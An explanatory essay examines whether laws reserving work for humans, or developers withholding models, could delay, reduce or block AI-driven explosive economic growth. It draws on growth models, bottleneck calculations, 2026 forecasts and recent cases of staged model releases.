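# Could developers or governments stop human-level AI from producing explosive economic growth?

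## The growth prediction and the objection to it

Gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, grows by about 3% a year. Explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year or more. In standard models of economic growth, it follows once AI can do most human work at low cost, and a number of economists and AI researchers take this prediction seriously. One objection is that even if such AI exists, its developers might withhold it or governments might restrict its use, and output would then keep growing much as it does now. Anton Korinek, who heads research on the economics of transformative AI at the developer Anthropic, made the general point in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026): "If the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact.

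### Growth rates and income levels

Davidson (2021) used this 30% threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added the requirement that output exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30%, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

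Growth rates are hard to judge by feel. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) advise readers to ask how much richer they expect people to be in fifteen years before working out the yearly rate. Someone who expects incomes to double is predicting growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual American rate. A tenfold increase over the same period would require growth of 16.6% a year.

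| Growth a year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

### What human-level AI includes

In this debate, human-level AI means AI that does most tasks about as well as a competent person, at a similar or lower cost, without being far beyond people. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) sort American jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. Cognitive occupations account for 62.4% of workers. An AI that could do everything in those jobs would therefore do most work, but would still leave building, cooking, cleaning, driving and much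 of nursing to people.

Full substitution is a stronger assumption. Davidson illustrates it with imaginary "AI robots" that can perform any task a human labourer can, for less money. Superhuman AI would do things that no person can, such as inventing technologies faster than any human laboratory could. The most dramatic growth predictions assume full substitution, and some add superhuman research. Davidson concludes from a survey of models that explosive growth needs AI that speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and deploying new technology as well as ordinary production. If AI automates a fixed set of tasks and then stops, the boost to growth is temporary.

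This distinction matters to the objection because a restriction can give an AI that could fully substitute for people the same economic effect as one that can do only most tasks. It makes little difference to output whether people keep a task because AI cannot do it or because the law forbids AI to do it.

### Why the models predict acceleration

In a typical growth model, output depends on capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour and technology. Investment can increase capital but not the number of workers, so each addition to capital raises output by less. Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps making more and better laptops, which help at first but eventually outnumber the people who can use them.

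According to Davidson, labour was part of the loop until about 1880. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again, so growth sped up over thousands of years. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI would restore the loop, because firms can spend output on more AI systems. Growth economists call an input "accumulable" when more output leads to more of it, and the prediction depends on labour becoming accumulable. The historical part of the argument is weaker, because Davidson grants that the ancient data are poor and that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution may fit them too.

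The argument does not need the ancient data, however. Erdil and Besiroglu set it out with one equation:

Y = AK^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which now includes the AI systems that do the work. Labour has no term of its own. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to capital. Technology improves with research spending, I, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out:

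growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

A permanent doubling of research spending speeds up progress at first. As A rises, progress slows to its old rate, and by then technology stands higher by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so that a doubling of research eventually raises technology by about a quarter. Now suppose that the economy doubles its capital and its research spending together. Output rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ + β), which is more than double whenever

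λ/φ + β > 1

When λ/φ is 0.32, growth accelerates only if β exceeds 0.68. Above that threshold, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, so the growth rate keeps rising as the economy grows, for as long as the model applies.

Capital earns about 40% of income in the United States today. In a simple model, that corresponds to a β of 0.4 and brings the sum to 0.72, which is too low for growth to accelerate. If AI could do all the work, a firm could double its output by copying a factory and its entire staff, so β would be 1. Predicting explosive growth therefore amounts to predicting that AI will raise β from about 0.4 to well above 0.68. Any work that people must still do would hold β down.

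Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could become explosive without technological progress. If digital workers are cheap enough, investment can expand the workforce fast enough to cause this. In their model, growth passes 30% a year when a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. To estimate that cost, they guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Enough computing power to match it cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, explosive growth requires a savings rate of 20%, which Western countries have often reached.

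The $15,000 figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also a respectable estimate, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The figure also leaves out robot bodies and the effect of a surge in demand on chip prices. They also estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. Other considerations lower the cost. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and developers can train one good system and run as many copies as their machines allow. The calculation shows that the numbers are not absurd, and Erdil and Besiroglu claim little more for it.

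Their remaining argument relies on the difference between a growth effect, a lasting change in the rate of growth, and a level effect, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Even partial automation could produce a large level effect, which would count as explosive growth while it lasted if it were large and fast enough. A tenfold rise in output over nine years is growth of almost 30% a year, but spread over thirty years it is 8% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive.

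After weighing the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn that the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Two years earlier, Davidson gave a more than one-in-three chance that even fully capable AI robots would lead to explosive growth.

### The objection and its first critics

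Davidson's report already lists regulation of AI use among the bottlenecks that could slow growth, along with material extraction, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. A bottleneck is a task or input that output depends on but that does not expand when the others do. Davidson replied that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be huge, and that only one country would need to remove them. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that any bottleneck, regulatory or otherwise, would prevent 30% growth, but admitted to having spent very little time on the question.

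The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing the report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thought 30% growth very unlikely and spent more time on the political obstacles. He argued that growth at that rate would quickly make existing equipment and skills worthless. Airplane owners and pilots, for example, would try to block whatever was replacing them. Governments already struggle to protect displaced workers and firms at ordinary rates of change. Jones added that most people live in countries that have failed to use even existing technology, often because of how those countries are governed.

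Davidson answered that AI might do most of the work in medicine or law while a qualified human gave "the legal stamp of approval", and that places with looser rules would prosper and attract imitators. Jones was not persuaded, arguing that doctors and lawyers would resist being displaced and that public employees have powerful unions. Jones added that if the law kept part of a job for humans, that part would become the bottleneck, and "the AI doesn't get you very far". This second point is more troubling for Davidson's position, because it means that opponents of AI could hold back a good deal of output with only a partial victory in the right place.

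Davidson and Jones moved closer during the exchange. Davidson agreed that political resistance "could delay things significantly" but did not think it could prevent explosive growth permanently, because if even one region allowed full automation, others would copy it or it would come to dominate world output. Jones granted that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed Davidson's report, for the same worry about regulation, and they add privacy, intellectual property, legal liability, and alarm at a powerful new technology as motives for it.

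All of this concerns governments and the groups that lobby them, but developers could achieve the same result without a law. They could practice deployment restraint, which means choosing to withhold, delay or narrow access to a model they have already built. This is less effective than it looks, because a company that keeps a model from its customers can still use it for its own research.

### Delayed, reduced or blocked

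The word "stop" covers three outcomes. One is delay, where growth accelerates later than it otherwise would. If a worldwide ban held for ten years and then collapsed, output growing at 3% a year would rise by about a third during the ban, and explosive growth would follow. The delay would postpone very rapid enrichment and give people ten years to prepare for it, but the prediction would still come true.

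Growth counts as reduced if it speeds up but stays below the explosive range. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* gives an idea of the sizes involved. In its simulations, an economy that lets AI act as an autonomous agent grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that restricts AI to being a tool used by humans, and is almost four times as large by 2045. A rule restricting AI to being a tool would therefore sacrifice a very large amount of output, but the economy would still grow.

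Explosive growth is blocked only if growth stays near its historical rate for decades even though human-level AI exists. This standard is demanding, and Erdil and Besiroglu judge that regulation is unlikely to meet it.

Delay can lead to the other outcomes, depending on what AI would have done without the restriction. If AI would have raised the growth rate lastingly, growth accelerates once the restriction ends. If it would only have raised the level of output, however much, governments that lift the restriction slowly, one profession or one country at a time, can spread the gain over so many years that growth is not explosive in any of them. A temporary restriction could then make the prediction of 30% growth wrong, even though the world would eventually get all of the extra output.

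### Two forecasts from September 2026

Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it helps when used, and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
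| Share of the economy's work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth, year to the start of 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
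| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI the model economy grows by 2% a year. The paper measures growth in logarithms, so the extreme scenario's 15.4% is about 16.6% in ordinary terms, enough to multiply income by ten in fifteen years. Even this is only a little over halfway to explosive growth, and the scenario covers one rich country instead of the world. Growth could be faster than this, because Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics and most of the feedback by which AI could speed up AI research. They say their model cannot generate the research-driven explosions found elsewhere in the literature. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, several economists who read a draft disagreed about the range. Some thought the extreme case was only a thought experiment, and others thought the modest case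 understated what is already visible in the data.

This model does not represent legal restriction directly. Korinek and colleagues list political economy among their omissions, and the public guide says the model leaves out policy responses. A restriction could enter only through the assumption about how widely people use AI. The paper's rough formula for the gain in productivity multiplies labour's share of income, the share of tasks affected, the share of use and the gain per use (in logarithms). In the extreme scenario this comes to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14.4%. If AI became just as capable but laws and cautious developers held its use down to the 20% of the modest scenario, the gain would fall by two thirds to 4.8%, which is still larger than the 3.2% of the substantial scenario. By this formula, even a severe restriction would reduce growth without blocking it if the restriction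 were spread evenly across the economy. The formula does not cover a restriction aimed at the few tasks that everything else depends on.

Moll and Imas are much more doubtful about very fast growth, though not because they doubt the technology. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They also accept the theory, and show that an ordinary textbook model produces a growth explosion with suitable numbers. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, which they offer as a yardstick rather than a forecast.

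Their reason is that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold at once:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to go on spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of shifting their money to goods that still need human hands or scarce materials.
- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value created.
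- AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology itself improves explosively.

Moll and Imas have bet money that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would lose the bet if growth matched the pace of the extreme scenario for a full year.

Legal restriction and the withholding of models are not among the five headings, but both would work through the same conditions. A law that reserved medical or legal decisions for humans would prevent economy-wide automation and push spending towards the work that AI was not allowed to do. The objection from restriction therefore adds to Moll and Imas's case. It also loses some of its importance if they are right, because explosive growth would not appear in the next decade even without restrictions.

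### What AI has added to output so far

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis completed in June 2026, found that the effects of AI on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far". American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute the rise mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Effects on employment were small and mixed. AI's effects were clearest in investment, where spending on data centres had surged, and in the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs. They still think that large and lasting productivity effects are likely to come.

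Given how little AI is used, its effect on growth should be small. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the economy's work tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. By their formula, this gives a total productivity gain of 0.25% to 0.4%, too small to stand out in national statistics. Carollo and colleagues also found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Even without a ban, habit, cost and the slow pace of reorganising work can keep a capable technology out of most workplaces for years. The effect of a restriction should therefore be measured against the growth that would have occurred if firms had adopted AI at their own pace, and in the early years that effect may be small.

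## How much of the economy would have to stay closed to AI

If the tasks that a law reserves for humans become the bottleneck, as Benjamin Jones argued, how much the law limits growth depends on those tasks' share of the economy, how much the rest of the economy relies on them, and whether people displaced by AI elsewhere can move into them. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula accounts for all three factors. They devised it for tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, but it applies equally to what they call an "artificial bottleneck", such as a ban on unsupervised AI in courtrooms or hospitals.

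### Output when people keep a share of the tasks

Suppose that production consists of a great many tasks of equal importance, and that X is the amount of work that goes into one of them. Total output is

Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

A is the level of technology. The parameter ρ is below zero, and the further below zero it is, the more the tasks depend on one another. At ρ = −1 the expression is a harmonic mean, which gives the average speed of a trip whose legs are equally long. A driver who covers both halves of a trip at 50 km an hour averages 50. If the second half took no time, the average would rise to 100, the highest possible while the first half is still driven at 50.

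Before AI arrives, the economy spreads its people and equipment evenly across tasks, so each task receives the same input, I, and output is A × I. Once AI arrives, the law reserves a share f of tasks for humans, and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest. Because ρ is negative, X^ρ shrinks to zero as X grows, so the AI tasks drop out of the average and only the reserved tasks limit output.

If all the displaced people and equipment can move into the reserved tasks, each of these receives I/f instead of I, and output becomes

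Y = A × (f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

At ρ = −1 the exponent is −2, so output rises by a factor of 1/f².

Licensing can prevent that move. If the law requires a doctor's approval and the profession admits no more doctors, displaced office workers cannot help. Each reserved task still receives only I, and

Y = A × (f × I^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −1 this is a factor of 1/f, as with the driver who can speed up only half the trip.

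| Share of tasks reserved (ρ = −1) | Rise in output if workers can move in | Rise in output if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

Closing a profession to new entrants therefore restricts output much more than requiring that a human do the work. With a tenth of tasks reserved for humans, closing entry removes nine tenths of the potential output. Training takes years even where entry is open, so a real economy would probably start near the right-hand column and move towards the middle one.

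Erdil and Besiroglu say that assuming unlimited AI exaggerates the results when f is small. If AI instead raises the input to each open task tenfold, the law reserves 30% of tasks and nobody can move between tasks, then at ρ = −1 output rises by a factor of 1/(0.3 + 0.7/10), or about 2.7. That is close to the 3.3 that unlimited AI would give. The gap is much wider for the largest number in the table. With a tenth of tasks reserved, free movement and tenfold input elsewhere, output rises by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

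### How fast the gain arrives

These factors describe a one-time rise in the level of output, and whether it counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. A fourfold rise averages less than 30% a year if it takes more than about five years, and less than 5% a year only if it takes more than about 28.

| Total rise in output | Averages under 30% a year if it takes more than | Averages under 5% a year if it takes more than |
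|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 years | 14 years |
| 4 times | 5.3 years | 28 years |
| 10 times | 8.8 years | 47 years |
| 16 times | 11 years | 57 years |
| 100 times | 18 years | 94 years |

The table counts only the gain from AI. If ordinary growth of 3% a year continued alongside it, total growth would stay under 5% only if a fourfold rise from AI took more than about 72 years. Growth could also be much faster than average in some years. A fourfold rise over a decade averages 15% a year, but growth could pass 30% in one or two of those years.

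Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the gain might come too slowly for growth to be explosive at any point. They also admit that nobody has good information about f, and that the argument itself doesn't rule out a value of 25% or more.

Permanently reserving some tasks for people also limits growth after the initial gain. Once AI does as much of the open tasks as anyone could want, more AI adds nothing, and output can grow only as fast as the work people do in the reserved tasks. That depends on how many people there are and how quickly they get better at their jobs. A permanent restriction therefore rules out a lasting rise in the growth rate, but not a decade or two of very fast growth on the way to the new level of output.

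### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They drew on the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". Farming and manufacturing have become far more productive, and as a result their share of GDP has often fallen, while the share of slower-improving services has grown.

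Charles Jones calls the hard-to-improve tasks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026). A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only when the "vast majority" of weak links are gone. He thinks American growth per person, which has been about 2% a year for 150 years, could then rise above 5%.

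The simplest model in the essay combines an easy task and a hard one as a harmonic mean. If machines do unlimited amounts of the easy task, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), where s is the easy task's share of GDP. This matches 1/f, the factor for workers who cannot move. The formula with s is easier to use because statisticians can measure shares of GDP, but nobody can count all the tasks in an economy. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

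The estimated gains in output stay small even when AI does much more. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that output would rise by a little under a fifth if AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. A calculation in Jones's essay gives 19% even though cognitive labour there makes up half of all inputs, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the journal's managing editor.

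Both results depend on how easily one task can substitute for another. Combining the tasks with a harmonic mean would have given gains of 50% and 100%. Both results also assume that workers replaced by AI produce nothing elsewhere. If they could all move into the remaining work and do it as well as those already there, the gain in Jones and Tonetti's example would be 78%.

### How badly the tasks need one another

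Economists usually use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It equals 1/(1−ρ), so ρ = −1 gives σ = 0.5. When σ is below 1, the scarce input holds output back.

Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a review of American evidence by Knoblach and colleagues, which found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution. That puts ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. Erdil and Besiroglu say massive gains would be impossible only if ρ were below about −2, which they think is probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti use a baseline elasticity of 0.3, which puts ρ at −2.3, so the two papers disagree about whether ρ is below that threshold.

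Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which average 0.3, and two recent papers that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that even these estimates are too high here, because they measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and part of that flexibility comes from firms automating new tasks. If the list of automated tasks were fixed, as it might be by law, substitution would be harder. They also note that the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% between 2000 and the mid-2020s, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce such a fall, but the fall does not show how far below 1 the elasticity is.

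This is a good reason to prefer the lower figures, but none of the estimates comes from an economy in which some inputs grew a hundredfold while a law kept others fixed. The estimates are also averages, and people might have far fewer substitutes for a surgeon than for a notary.

A low elasticity of substitution between tasks limits growth less than Erdil and Besiroglu's remark implies. By their own formula, if a tenth of tasks were reserved for humans and workers could move freely between tasks, output would still rise about 32-fold at ρ = −2, an elasticity of one third. However low the elasticity, output would rise by a factor of at least 1/f, where f is the reserved share of tasks, because displaced workers would move into the reserved tasks and multiply the labour there by 1/f. If they could not move, the gain would shrink towards zero as the elasticity fell. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity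 of 0.3, reserving a tenth of tasks allows a 27-fold rise with free movement and a 2.7-fold rise without it.

The same formulas can be solved for the share of the economy that a law would have to close to AI to prevent explosive growth. The table assumes unlimited AI in the rest of the economy, ordinary growth of 3% a year in addition to the growth from AI, and a single worldwide law, since a restriction in only some countries would limit growth less.

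| Aim | Workers can move, σ = 0.5 | Workers can move, σ = 0.3 | Workers cannot move, σ = 0.5 | Workers cannot move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth under 30% a year for ten years | 31% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Average growth under 5% a year for thirty years | 75% | 67% | 56% | 26% |

The largest figures are too high to take literally. Labour earns about two thirds of American income, so a law that reserved 67% or 75% of the economy would cover every existing job, and AI could replace nobody. The figures are this high because the formula also assumes unlimited output from the tasks that machines already do. The difference between the rows is more reliable. A law that reserved between a tenth and a third of the economy could keep growth below the explosive range, and a much smaller share might be enough if professions were closed and tasks were hard to substitute. To keep growth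 near its present rate for a generation, the law would have to reserve at least a quarter of the economy under the assumptions most favourable to restriction, and more than half under most others.

### How long weak links last

The formulas treat AI's arrival as a single event. Jones and Tonetti also simulate it year by year, in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas make further automation possible. When they base the model on the history of American business as a whole, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated.

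In a faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate.

Both versions have a variant in which machines never take over 3% of tasks. This variant is meant to represent technical limits, but a permanent law would have the same effect. Growth first accelerates and then falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work, which is slower than growth today. In the slower version, this future would be indistinguishable from full automation for about 75 years. Permanently reserving a small set of tasks for people might therefore not noticeably slow growth for decades, until nearly everything else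 had been automated.

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate comes closer to showing how much growth a legal freeze might prevent. They consider what would have happened if, from 1950, machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did but had never taken over new ones. They estimate that American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, or about 1 of the 1.2 percentage points it achieved each year.

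The estimate is fragile because it relies on Jones and Tonetti asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and date their automation, a step they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as those dates imply, their method can barely show that machines improved faster than people. The simulations have also changed between drafts. The version discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) used an elasticity of 0.2, and growth reached 13% by 2040 in its fast case.

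Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It suggests that general-purpose robots might do most physical work by about 2030, leaving limits such as energy. This may be a fair reply to Jones and Tonetti, whose examples of lasting human work include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. But the objection does not apply where the law reserves work for humans, as licensing rules for electricians can, however good the robots become.

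Another objection applies to legal limits as well as technical ones. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks equally, whereas real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because the rewards there would be greatest. The model also assumes that each task is done by either a person or a machine, never both together. A law that required a human to do a task would usually still let that person use AI. If AI is unlimited in all other tasks and doubles what each person can do in the reserved ones, total output also doubles. A rule that required only a human signature could allow much larger increases, unless it also set how long the person had to spend on each case.

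### Work that growth does not need

Every task in these models is essential, so it does not matter which ones the law reserves for humans. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) drops that assumption. Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or its marginal value, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded.

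Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing food, shelter and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, delivering goods and keeping order. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges and perhaps academic economists. People would miss this work if there were less of it, but the rest of the economy could keep growing.

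Restrepo proves that if AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck tasks. People may keep some supplementary work, but this does not hinder growth, and output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. The proof is by contradiction. If only humans did some bottleneck task, AI's output would keep growing while the human contribution stayed fixed, so moving some computing power to that task would raise total output.

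A legal restriction forbids that move, so the theorem does not show that growth would overcome one. It does suggest that f should count only reserved work that is a bottleneck. A law that reserved a fifth of all jobs, all in hotels, theatres and craft workshops, might barely slow growth, while one that reserved a much smaller amount of work in power generation and freight could hold back the rest of the economy.

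Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, calls the examples illustrative and expects the boundary between bottleneck and supplementary work to depend on future tastes and technology. It also depends on the law, because lawmakers can turn supplementary work into a bottleneck by making other production wait for it. Judging is supplementary if courts only settle disputes between neighbours, but if every new power station needs a judge's approval, the number of judges limits the supply of electricity. A list of reserved jobs would show this only if it also recorded what depends on each job.

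### Doubts about the growth models

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond doubts the prediction of explosive growth for reasons largely unrelated to restrictions on AI. He expects AI to speed up science and technology dramatically, but regards the models behind 30% growth as little more than useful thought experiments.

One objection is that the models are too sensitive to returns to capital. If returns fall even slightly short of constant, growth eventually fades, and if they are slightly better, growth accelerates without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that β, the exponent on capital, only has to exceed 0.68, because research makes up for the missing 0.32. Hammond expects the contribution of research to shrink towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If it reached zero, growth would accelerate only if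 β exceeded 1, and even an AI that did all work would only raise it to 1. Any work that the law kept for humans would then make growth fade. But Hammond's main evidence is that ideas are getting harder to find, and the figure of 0.32 already allows for that.

Hammond adds that returns within one firm or industry need not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might reinvest its takings and grow more productive until its customers tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, where its ideas are of limited use. Spending also moves towards whatever still needs people. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earned about $17.50 an hour in 2023, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. If customers insist on human service, they keep some tasks closed to AI even where no law does. However, the barista is a poor example of a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, because an economy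 could keep growing without more baristas.

Hammond instead expects a series of surges as AI spreads from one use to the next. Together they would speed up growth temporarily, before it settled at a rate somewhat above today's. The larger the surge, the sooner it would end. This is close to a level effect, and the bottleneck formula can describe it without assuming increasing returns. This pattern would also make explosive growth easier to prevent, since even a temporary restriction could be enough.

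Hammond's last objection is that existing institutions could not support growth this fast. He argues that anyone who predicts AI will break through regulatory bottlenecks is also predicting widespread violations of property rights and a change of regime. China's growth of 10% a year is a weak precedent, because China was catching up from a much lower base. If Hammond is right, governments would need few new laws to restrict AI, because planning rules, licences and property rights written for slower growth would already impose many of the restrictions. Someone would have to repeal them before output could grow by 30% a year.

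## Developers that withhold their models

A developer that doesn't release a new model keeps it out of the whole economy, not just the part that a law can close to AI. People would still use the AI already on sale. Korinek and colleagues estimate that Americans in mid-2026 used it for only about a tenth of the work tasks it could affect. If every developer stopped releasing better models and people used the existing ones for all of those tasks, the productivity gain would be about ten times its mid-2026 size, or 2.5% to 4%. The actual gain would probably be larger, because people keep finding new uses for a tool, but it would still raise the level of productivity modestly rather than its long-run growth rate.

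Developers could block explosive growth if all those able to build human-level AI withheld it completely for decades. So far, developers have withheld only part of what they had, and only for weeks or months.

### Three withheld models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. That August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own copy of the full-sized model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full version on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

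Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that attackers could do severe damage with such skills and that defenders needed a head start. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to sell models of the same class.

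Anthropic announced on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare. It said that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. On 9 June, it decided that its new safeguards were good enough and put Claude Fable 5 on general sale (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 does not answer most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

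Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that let security teams apply for one of three levels of access from 6 October. Six months after the first announcement, anyone could buy a model with Mythos's general abilities, but only vetted customers could use its hacking skills.

Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, also to keep it from hackers. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such a model safely "requires a phased approach". Google gave access first to vetted cybersecurity experts, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* noted that paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, but that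 Google had set no date for a general launch. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

| Model | Withheld | First users | General access | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | The public, with smaller versions | 5 November 2019 | Almost 9 months |
| Claude Mythos | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 with some abilities blocked | 9 weeks |
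| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Vetted cybersecurity experts | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

The waits get shorter down the table, but three cases are too few to show a trend, and Google's wait may partly reflect ordinary launch preparations. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the release followed months of delays and was an attempt to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic. The table omits the US export controls of June 2026 and Anthropic's temporary suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

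### What still reaches the economy

In a staged release, a developer may publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did, or serve a few groups first, as Google did, but everyone eventually gets the whole product. If every new model arrives six months late, the economy runs six months behind but grows just as fast. Growth slows only if the delay keeps lengthening. Suppose that AI would raise output by 30% a year if developers released each model at once. To cut that to 5%, they would have to lengthen the delay by almost ten months every year. After a decade, their customers would be using models about eight years old.

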